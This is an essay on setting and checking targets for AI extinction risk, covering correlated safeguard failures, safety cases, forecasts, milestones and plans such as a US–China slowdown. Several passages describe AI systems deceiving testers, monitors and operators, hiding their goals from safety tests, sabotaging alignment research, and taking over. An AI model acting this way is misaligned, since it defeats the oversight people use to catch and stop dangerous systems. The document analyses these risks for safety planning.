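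Suppose a dangerous AI system can cause extinction only if the safety tests miss the danger, the monitoring fails to catch the system misbehaving, and the operators fail to shut it down. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. The result changes a great deal if the failures have anything in common:

| Assumption | Chance that every safeguard fails |
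|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a 1% chance of a common cause that defeats all of them | 1.1% |
| Five safeguards instead of three, with the same common cause | 1.0% |
| Three safeguards that each fail 90% of the time in the hardest 5% of cases, and 10% of the time on average | 3.7% |

The common cause of the safeguards failing together could be a system clever enough to deceive testers, monitors and operators. Adding two more safeguards hardly helps, because it defeats those too.

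In the last row, the safeguards fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, even though no single fault links them. Littlewood and Strigini describe this pattern in software. Programmers once hoped to make very reliable systems by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

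Testing may not reveal that different versions of a program tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of tests would probably show no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the layered picture to the survival of humanity. They describe four ways to survive, any one of which would be enough:

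- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

To get the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. In their examples, the layers work with these probabilities:

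| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

(The paper says the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's. That factor applies to the chance of destruction. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times as high.)

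These totals cover a few thousand years, so the average risk per century is much lower. Spread evenly over 3,000 years, the moderate optimist's 6.25% is about 0.2% per century, twice the sample target of 0.1%. The totals also include outcomes other than extinction, because the definition of destruction covers a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of human autonomy. But if all the danger fell within one century, each layer would have to work about 82% of the time to bring the total down to 0.1%.

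Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers because every layer faces serious difficulties, and they conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus at most an 80% chance needs at least a 75% chance of survival through alignment or oversight to get the risk below 5%, and at least 99.5% to get it below 0.1%.

Conditional probabilities are the right way to handle common causes, but only if the people estimating them really imagine that the earlier failures have happened. If alignment has failed, the systems may be working against their overseers, so a 90% chance that oversight works would be hard to defend. James Fodor's estimate of 1 in 2,000 also comes from multiplying four conditions for catastrophe. His result is much lower only because his inputs are lower, and neither calculation supplies evidence for its inputs.

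### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

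Suppose a developer argues that the risk from its systems this century is one in a billion. A regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk of extinction if it is. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. This uses up half of a 0.1% budget. If the developer refined its calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would barely change.

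A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. In 1954, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025), Strigini asks what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

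A closer parallel is the Brookhaven collider, which had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on Earth having survived natural collisions, but no one would be here to observe that record if Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, though the physicists could not have known that in advance.

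When an estimate is moderate, a flaw in it could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. One objection is that no action would be allowed under this reasoning, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, and that *not* dropping one seems just as likely to cause it. AI is different because researchers can describe several ways it might cause extinction.

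A second argument can greatly reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000, and the contribution to the risk would fall to 1 in 200,000. But arguments can share mistakes, just as safeguards can. If the second argument had a 30% chance of being flawed when the first was, the contribution would be about 1 in 6,700. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team try to show that the system is dangerous, and checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

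### Safety cases and guarantees

Developers increasingly plan to present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "this model cannot help a novice carry out a major cyberattack", and divides it into smaller claims with evidence for each. It should also list "defeaters", claims that would undermine the argument if true.

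The more claims a safety case depends on, the harder it is to show that a strict target has been met. If a case depends on twenty independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are true is about 82%. To be 99.9% sure of the whole case, the developer would need about 99.995% confidence in each claim.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, also think that safety cases leave out too much. People who write safety cases look for enough evidence to support a claim of safety, so they may never map all the ways the system could cause harm. They may also replace a claim they cannot test with one they can, such as "the model failed these forty hacking tasks". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage people to notice only supporting evidence, and that they would work better if their writers tried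 to show that a system was *unsafe*.

Touzet and colleagues propose combining two methods from older industries. In a deterministic analysis, engineers choose a severe accident and show that the design can withstand it, however unlikely it is. For example, a nuclear plant's emergency cooling must prevent core damage after a major pipe breaks, even if the worst single failure of a safety system also occurs. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers estimate the likelihood and harm of as many accidents as they can identify. AI developers would provide guarantees against the most severe events and probabilities for the rest, independent experts would check the work, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

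The US Navy relies even more on guarantees. After a submarine's hull has passed inspections and tests, officials certify it based on evidence others can verify. They do not accept probability estimates for this purpose, though engineers have used them to study new hazards such as lithium-ion batteries.

Guarantees are hardest to get for AI because developers train their systems instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how the result works. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI that people can prove safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even better proofs would apply only to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real world. A proof might show that no program on a computer can reach the internet, but it would not cover a technician who plugs in the wrong cable. The claim that an AI will not cause human extinction is much harder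 to state formally than a claim about a computer's network connections.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Researchers have begun to build probabilistic models of particular dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides each risk into how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm success would do. Suppose, for example, that AI raised the number of attempts at a certain cyberattack from 100 to 150 a year and the success rate from 5% to 8%. Successful attacks would rise from 5 to 12 a year. At $2 million each, the yearly damage would rise from $10 million to $24 million.

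*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) puts this into practice. The researchers first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using past attacks and intelligence reports. They then linked measurements of AI ability to the steps of an attack. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people revise their estimates after seeing anonymous feedback from the group. Language models supplied further estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. A computer drew repeatedly from the ranges of estimates to produce a distribution of possible harm for the whole scenario.

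Other researchers do not give precise probabilities. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts risks into bands of likelihood and six levels of severity, up to global catastrophe, because precise numbers would be misleading for events with little history. In 2017, Barrett and Baum drew fault trees for a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI but did not assign probabilities.

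The numerical work is most advanced for cyberattacks, which have a baseline and a record of losses. So far it has produced estimates for particular attacks and steps, and none of these models can be used to show that total extinction risk is below 0.1%. The general methodology is also meant to cover loss of control, but modellers would have no past cases to draw on, so they would have to rely on judgment for nearly every input.

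Such models could still show that the world had missed a target. If a well-supported model put the extinction risk from one kind of engineered pandemic at 0.3% this century, that risk alone would exceed the 0.1% limit. To show that the world had met the target, researchers would have to cover every important route to extinction, including any that nobody has thought of.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

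Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Past cases.** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has ever happened.
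- **A reliable theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. AI risk depends on future technology and politics, for which nobody has such a theory.
- **The forecaster's judgment.** In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

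A good track record would not show whose estimate of a very small risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Confidently telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. By the same reasoning, if the minimum were 0.1%, it would take about a trillion forecasts even with the more sensitive rule. No realistic track record could therefore show that a forecaster habitually said 0.1% when the true probability was one in a million.

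Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. Under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so a cautious forecaster will round up. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because they argue that a government should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

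Price replies to this kind of scepticism that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with rough probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch.

A decision does imply something about probability, but it may be only an upper limit. Suppose that delaying an AI system would cost the world $1 trillion, and that a regulator values each of 8.3 billion lives at $10 million. If the regulator approves the system by weighing costs against benefits, it is acting as if the delay would reduce extinction risk by less than about 1 in 83,000. The regulator might think the reduction would be 1 in 100,000 or zero, and the approval is not evidence that either figure is correct. Rough probabilities may be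 unavoidable in such decisions, but that does not make them reliable enough to prove that a target has been met.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgment about probabilities when they say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are the wrong choice. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

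Software engineers have had a similar argument. Some oppose numerical reliability claims because they think such claims waste money and tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini share the worry about unsupported claims but still prefer probabilities, because probabilities show how much doubt remains. They think that if the evidence cannot support a failure rate of one in a billion, it is useful for the regulator to know that before approving the system. Reporting that the evidence falls short seems better than inventing a number or refusing to estimate one.

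### Which targets remain usable

On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a government should not use 0.1% or any other extinction probability as a legal test. It could still set limits on observable things, such as serious incidents or the results of security tests. A private company could also use an extinction target for its own planning, since Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using such forecasts in public policy.

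Price thinks the sample target can at least help people decide whether current risks are too high. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert differed by a factor of eight, but both put the risk above 0.1%, so they could agree that the world had not met the target. Such forecasters would stop agreeing as the risk approached the target, because reasonable estimates would then fall on both sides of it.

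The formula for flawed arguments limits how strict a demonstrable target can be. The table shows the largest acceptable chance of a flaw if the whole limit is available for that doubt:

| Limit per century | Chance of a flaw allowed if extinction risk would then be 5% | If it would then be 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (sample target) | 1 in 50 | Any |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500 | Any |
| 1 in a million (Russell's more lenient limit) | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 |
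| 1 in 10^13 (Kent, present lives only) | 1 in 500 billion | 1 in 100 million |

For a system that could easily cause extinction if its safeguards failed, an exceptionally good safety argument might support the sample target. It is hard to imagine one that could support Russell's limit, and none could support Kent's. For a system too weak to do much damage even if the argument were wrong, an argument could realistically support both the sample target and Russell's limit. Developers can therefore show most convincingly that they have met a strict target by showing that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but they can't do this once their models have that ability.

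## Milestones or a single final target

Developers whose models could cause a catastrophe need a goal, even if they can't yet prove that they have met a strict target. One option is a single final number, such as the sample target of 0.1% per century. Another is a series of decreasing risk levels, such as 10%, then 1%, then 0.1%. People could also aim for observable achievements that they expect to lower the risk, such as an international pause in AI development or a reliable way to detect deception by AI systems.

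### One final number

A final target lets planners work backwards to the safeguards they need. If a system would cause extinction unless its safeguards worked, a target of 0.1% means that the chance of all the safeguards failing together can be at most one in a thousand, and planners can look for a combination that achieves this. A final target also makes it hard to claim success too early, since a developer that has cut the risk from 25% to 5% still has to cut it by a factor of fifty.

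But a final target gives little help with decisions today. Suppose one policy would lower the risk from 25% to 20% and another would lower it from 25% to 1%. Both miss a target of 0.1%, so a government that asked only whether a policy met the target would rank them equally. Yet the second policy achieves 96% of the required reduction. In a population of 8.3 billion, it would prevent about two billion expected deaths, while lowering the risk further, from 1% to 0.1%, would prevent about 75 million.

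A strict number can also draw effort towards unlikely cases. In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates how hard the problem is, which nobody controls, from how competently civilisation responds to it. He recommends improving the response wherever that gains the most, rather than trying to ensure safety however hard the problem turns out to be.

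For example, suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, a 29% chance that it is moderately hard and a 1% chance that it is practically impossible. If research could cut the chance of catastrophe in the moderately hard case from 50% to 10%, the overall risk would fall by 11.6 percentage points. Preparing for the impossible case could lower it by at most one point. But nobody could get the total below 0.1% without dealing with the impossible case, perhaps by policing every powerful computer in the world. Carlsmith warns that planning for the worst cases can lead to highly coercive global government, but he still thinks it is well worth improving humanity's chances in case the problem is extremely hard.

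A regulator would also struggle to enforce a final numerical target. It could rarely verify that a powerful system met the target, so it would have to refuse nearly all such systems or rely on someone's judgment.

### Risk run on the way to the target

If the target is a yearly rate, it ignores the risk that people run before they reach it. Suppose the extinction risk is 1% a year for ten years, 0.1% a year for the next ten, and 0.001% a year after that. The world reaches the target rate in year 21, but the risk for the whole century is more than a hundred times the sample target:

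| Years | Risk per year | Chance of extinction in these years, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1% | 9.56% |
| 11–20 | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| 21–100 | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| Whole century | | 10.5% |

A better target also caps the total risk. As with Ord's series, the total can never exceed the sum of the yearly risks, so keeping that sum below the cap is enough.

Risk at the final rate counts toward the century's cap. Eighty years at 0.001% per year add up to about 0.08%. A cap of 1% would leave 0.92% for the first twenty years, while a cap of 0.1% would leave only 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Keeping the century's total below 0.1% would therefore require almost no risk during the transition.

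The cap also determines how fast the risk has to fall. If the yearly risk starts at h and halves every H years, the risks add up to about 1.44 × h × H. The table below starts from 1% a year:

| The yearly risk halves every | Time to reach 0.001% a year | Total risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years (aviation's pace) | 100 years | 13.4% |
| 5 years | 50 years | 7.0% |
| 2 years | 20 years | 2.8% |
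| 1 year | 10 years | 1.4% |
| 8 months | 6.6 years | 1.0% |
| 25 days | 8 months | 0.1% |

The realistic way to meet a cap of 0.1% is to postpone dangerous systems until the yearly risk from running them would start far below 1%, because nobody is likely to halve the risk every 25 days.

The cap has to apply to a century that starts on a fixed date. If developers only had to show each January that the risk over the next hundred years was below 1%, they could run a 0.9% risk that year, promise to be much safer later, and do the same the following January. After ten years, they would have exposed humanity to a total risk of 8.6% without breaking the rule.

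### A ladder of risk levels

Milestones give people a nearer goal and credit for reaching it. Regulators can also attach a consequence to each milestone, for example by banning the deployment of superhuman systems until the risk is below 1%. Researchers have published several numbers that could serve as milestones, but most are forecasts rather than targets.

Yudkowsky and Soares set the most lenient standard. They call an advanced AI system "safe" if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. This standard is meaningful only for systems powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, because a weak chatbot would pass easily. A system with a 49% chance of killing everyone would also pass, although its expected deaths would be about 490 times what the sample target allows in a century.

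They don't consider a 50% risk a good result. They think nearly all the difficulty lies in lowering the chance of disaster from near certainty, and that anyone who managed that could probably lower it much further. Soares compares this to a computation with random steps that gives the right answer 51% of the time. Running it about 24,000 times and taking the majority answer would give the right answer 99.9% of the time, but only if the errors in each run are independent. If the 49% represents doubt about whether an alignment method works at all, repeating the method won't help, and humanity may not survive a failed deployment to try again.

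Ryan Greenblatt forecasts that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He adds that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If the 7% refers to AI takeover, his guess that a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction would imply an extinction risk of about 1.8%, or 18 times the sample target. A government that adopted 7% as its goal would be treating a forecast of what a serious effort could achieve as a reason to stop there.

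David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is more optimistic. In January 2026, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI. In July 2026, he recommended "Plan A", a slowdown agreed by the United States and China. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows the plan. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse, so he isn't treating a 15% risk as success.

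Goals between 50% and 0.1% are harder to find. One alignment researcher tentatively suggested that people worried about AI takeover should aim for enough coordination to reduce the risk to 1%, instead of settling for about 10%.

| Level | Event | Who | Goal or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than a billion deaths from deploying one system | Yudkowsky and Soares | Minimum for calling a powerful system safe |
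| 15% | Total catastrophe, despite a US–Chinese slowdown | Kokotajlo | Forecast |
| 7% | Existential catastrophe from misalignment, given strong political will | Greenblatt | Forecast |
| 5–8% | Human extinction from AI, with no further progress on alignment | Dalrymple | Forecast |
| 1% | AI takeover | An alignment researcher | Tentative goal |
| 0.1% per century | Human extinction from AI | Sample target | Goal |

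These numbers aren't successive milestones on one scale because they cover different events. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains that AI systems with complete power might keep people alive if they cared about them even slightly, or might kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion. Going from a 1% risk of takeover to a 0.1% risk of extinction could therefore take much less than a tenfold improvement.

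Even with a single event, people may disagree about which level the world has reached. If the milestones were 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the world would still be working towards 1% by the median AI expert's estimate in the 2022 forecasting tournament (3%), but would already have passed it by the median superforecaster's (0.38%).

People can also get used to an intermediate level of risk. The researcher who suggested aiming for 1% had earlier given a talk about a plan for aligning powerful AI, and later estimated the risk of takeover under that plan at 10–20%. The researcher regretted having sounded too relaxed about an "objectively" terrible risk. It had come to feel low because the researcher's own earlier estimate was much higher and many colleagues were even more pessimistic.

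The British tolerability bands guard against this by requiring operators to keep reducing a risk after it falls below the upper limit. Ord's series goes further because it has no final level at which people may stop. Each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last.

### The asteroid survey

The search for dangerous asteroids shows how observable milestones can work. In 1998, Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 1 km across, according to *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. An impact by one this large could affect the whole planet.

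The goal did not include a probability, but scientists knew roughly how it related to risk. They estimated that asteroids over 1 km posed about 90% of the risk from impacts. As *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023) recounts, NASA reached the goal around 2010, which was about two years late.

To check a goal of 90%, astronomers also had to estimate how many asteroids they hadn't found. *Surveys, Astrometric Follow-up & Population Statistics* (2015) gives the rediscovery rate as one method. If a new survey detects 100 large asteroids and 90 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 90% complete. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) used data from a space telescope that detected asteroids in the same way whether or not they were already known. It extrapolated from 428 asteroids to a total of 981 larger than 1 km, give or take 19,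 and concluded that astronomers had met the goal.

If large asteroids posed 90% of the risk and astronomers found 90% of them, the search cut the estimated risk by about 81%, or roughly fivefold. By 2014, they had found 95%, which raises the reduction to about 86%. This assumes that every large asteroid posed the same risk and that none of the known ones will hit Earth. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) confirms that no known object has a meaningful chance of doing so.

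The asteroid search lowered the risk, understood as a degree of belief, without changing any asteroid's path. Astronomers could calculate where the asteroids they found would go, and none was on a collision course. If one had been, the estimated risk would have gone up, but people would have had a chance to deflect it.

In 2005, Congress set a harder goal: finding 90% of objects at least 140 m across by 2020. The *LSST Science Book, Version 2.0* (2009), which describes a planned observatory, interprets the new goal as extending knowledge of the danger about ten times further than the search for 1 km objects had. Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids* notes that Congress authorised no extra money for the work.

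By 2014, NASA had found only 10% of these objects. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) describes a report in which the agency's inspector general expected NASA to miss the deadline. The inspector general blamed understaffing and poor organisation, even though funding had grown tenfold in five years. An audit, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), puts the share at about 45% in April 2025 and reports that only one full-time civil servant was overseeing the planetary defence office.

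A new space telescope should complete the search, but NASA has delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028. The search will then take another ten to twelve years, so it would finish around 2040, twenty years late. NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

The numerical goal at least made the failure easy to see. If the goal had been only to "protect Earth from asteroids", officials could have claimed success in 2020. In 2022, Congress told NASA to give the telescope priority and to report every year until the agency reaches 90%.

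Even so, the percentage depends on an estimate of how many objects exist. By 2025, astronomers knew of 11,186 objects thought to be at least 140 m across, or about 47% of the total in a recent population model. Under the 2011 NEOWISE estimate of about 13,200 objects, the same catalogue would be about 85% complete. The comparison is rough because most of the newer sizes are inferred from brightness. Without finding any more asteroids, an agency that chose its own population estimate could get much closer to its goal.

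Whether NASA could have stopped after its first goal depends on what it wanted to prevent. An object 140 m across could devastate a region but would not cause human extinction. If the only aim was to prevent extinction, nearly all the benefit came from searching for the largest objects.

AI has no comparable list of dangers ranked by size, so nobody can say that a certain safety test removes 81% of the risk. Astronomers can also predict the orbit of an asteroid once they have found it, while AI developers keep replacing the models they have tested. A rediscovery rate is misleading if some objects are harder to detect than others. In AI testing, testers may keep finding the easy failures and miss a model that hides its goals.

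### Waystations for AI

Carlsmith lists possible intermediate goals for AI, which he calls waystations. They include:

- a global pause in the most advanced AI development
- AI systems that can safely do alignment research
- "enhanced" human researchers, for example detailed computer emulations of human brains
- a way to prove mathematically that an AI system has certain safety properties
- much better methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems
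- a powerful international coalition that takes the danger seriously.

Observers could check some of these waystations quite easily. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, so a pause is easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of extinction. But a waystation may leave most of the risk in place. Carlsmith points out that people who achieve a pause still need a plan for reaching one of two acceptable outcomes. They could gain the main benefits of superintelligent AI without losing control, or they could give up some of those benefits to stay in control. He thinks a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the path will be much easier.

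He also offers a simple model that helps show whether a milestone is real progress. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, meaning the most powerful systems it has built, and a *safety range*, meaning the most powerful systems it can build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. Suppose a breakthrough extends a developer's safety range by two levels of capability, but its frontier advances by three levels in the same year. The developer is then in more danger than before, even though it has reached a safety milestone.

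Carlsmith therefore wants progress in three areas: making more capable systems safe, measuring the risk, and holding back development when necessary. A target for safety research alone would leave out the other two, and a developer with excellent safety techniques could still mistakenly build a system that those techniques can't make safe.

Plan A turns several waystations into a sequence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which its authors present as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Before and during the pause, developers are to:

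1. build control systems in which separately trained AIs monitor one another, and have hostile testers try to defeat them;
2. train expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, even if nobody can yet guarantee this in every situation;
3. use large numbers of these AIs to speed up alignment research;
4. use that research to build systems that people can understand much better or prove safe.

If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. This protects against a common weakness of milestones, since neither a date nor partial success automatically allows developers to go on to superintelligence. But somebody still has to judge whether the expert-level AIs are honest, and deceptive AIs could sabotage research into their honesty.

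The plan also needs political support, and its authors put the chance that the world will adopt it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Greenblatt's view that even a partial or poorly executed version would help. In that respect it is more useful than an all-or-nothing target, because governments could begin with verification and openness about research before agreeing on anything else.

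### How far alignment work has come

It would be much easier to choose between milestones if people knew how much work remained. In early 2026, one writer who had followed the field since 2009 guessed that alignment was about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out detailed work that AI might soon be able to do under supervision. The writer compared the effort so far with two older projects, using rough estimates produced with the help of language models:

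| Project | Person-years of work |
|---|---|
| AI safety so far | 3,600 to 27,000 |
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo Moon landings | About 3.5 million |

The writer thinks alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe but easier than reaching the Moon. These comparisons can't show how much of the work is done, and the writer admits the 10% is a gut feeling. If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, the writer expects the work to be about 25% done in five years, or 50% on the more generous count. At 50% a year, the figures would be 40% and 80%.

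The percentage of work completed also doesn't determine how much risk remains. Suppose the risk is 25% now, with 10% of the work done, and will be 0.1% when all of it is done. If every equal portion of work cuts the risk by the same factor, the risk will be about 10% when the work is a quarter done, 2% when it is half done and 0.3% when it is 80% done. But if safety depends on one discovery that comes near the end, the risk could still be close to 25% when the work is 80% done.

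The writer expects a long final stage in which researchers know what to do but must still gradually reduce the chance of failure until it is reasonable to bet humanity's future on success. This conflicts with Soares's view that the remaining work should be comparatively easy once a powerful system has an even chance of sparing most people.

Experience in engineering suggests that the last stage of reducing risk will be long. Each halving of aviation risk took about a decade, and the last bugs in a program take far longer to find than the first. Soares could still be right if AI systems either have dangerous goals or don't, because a method that reliably gave them safe goals would remove most of the risk at once. But developers would need to be almost certain that the method worked, and getting from 90% to 99.9% confidence could take years.

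Some researchers think the hard part of AI safety is already over. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet.

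If Leike is right, a milestone that developers reach with today's models may be weak evidence about the risk from superhuman ones. It would be better to define each milestone by the systems it has to cover, as in "we can detect deception in models that are better than our own experts at hiding it". Researchers could practise by training deceptive models and asking separate teams to find out what is wrong with them, though no current model can fully stand in for a superhuman one.

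### When a milestone is missed

A single plan can combine all three kinds of goal. A government could cap the total risk of the transition at 1%, counted from a fixed date, and set a much lower yearly rate for the period afterwards. It could use observable achievements to decide whether developers may build the next level of system, and ask independent forecasters at each stage how much of the 1% remained. To discourage gaming, outsiders would choose the tests, and nobody could relax a requirement after a developer had failed it. Anthropic's repeated changes to its capability thresholds in 2026 show how easily a company can revise its own milestones.

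Such a plan would still depend on imprecise forecasts, but they would not need to be accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. If forecasters put the risk of the next step at 5%, the government would know to stop, even if the true risk were 2% or 10%.

The consequences of missing a milestone matter as much as the risk level it sets. NASA's missed deadline did not make asteroid impacts more likely, and cancelling the search would not have made anyone safer. AI developers create the risk themselves, so a government can respond to a missed milestone by stopping the work that causes the risk.

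Soares doubts that people would do this. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects that humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He prefers to shut down advanced AI development altogether. Even so, he thinks trying Plan A could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to order a shutdown, if they are willing to act on the warning signs.
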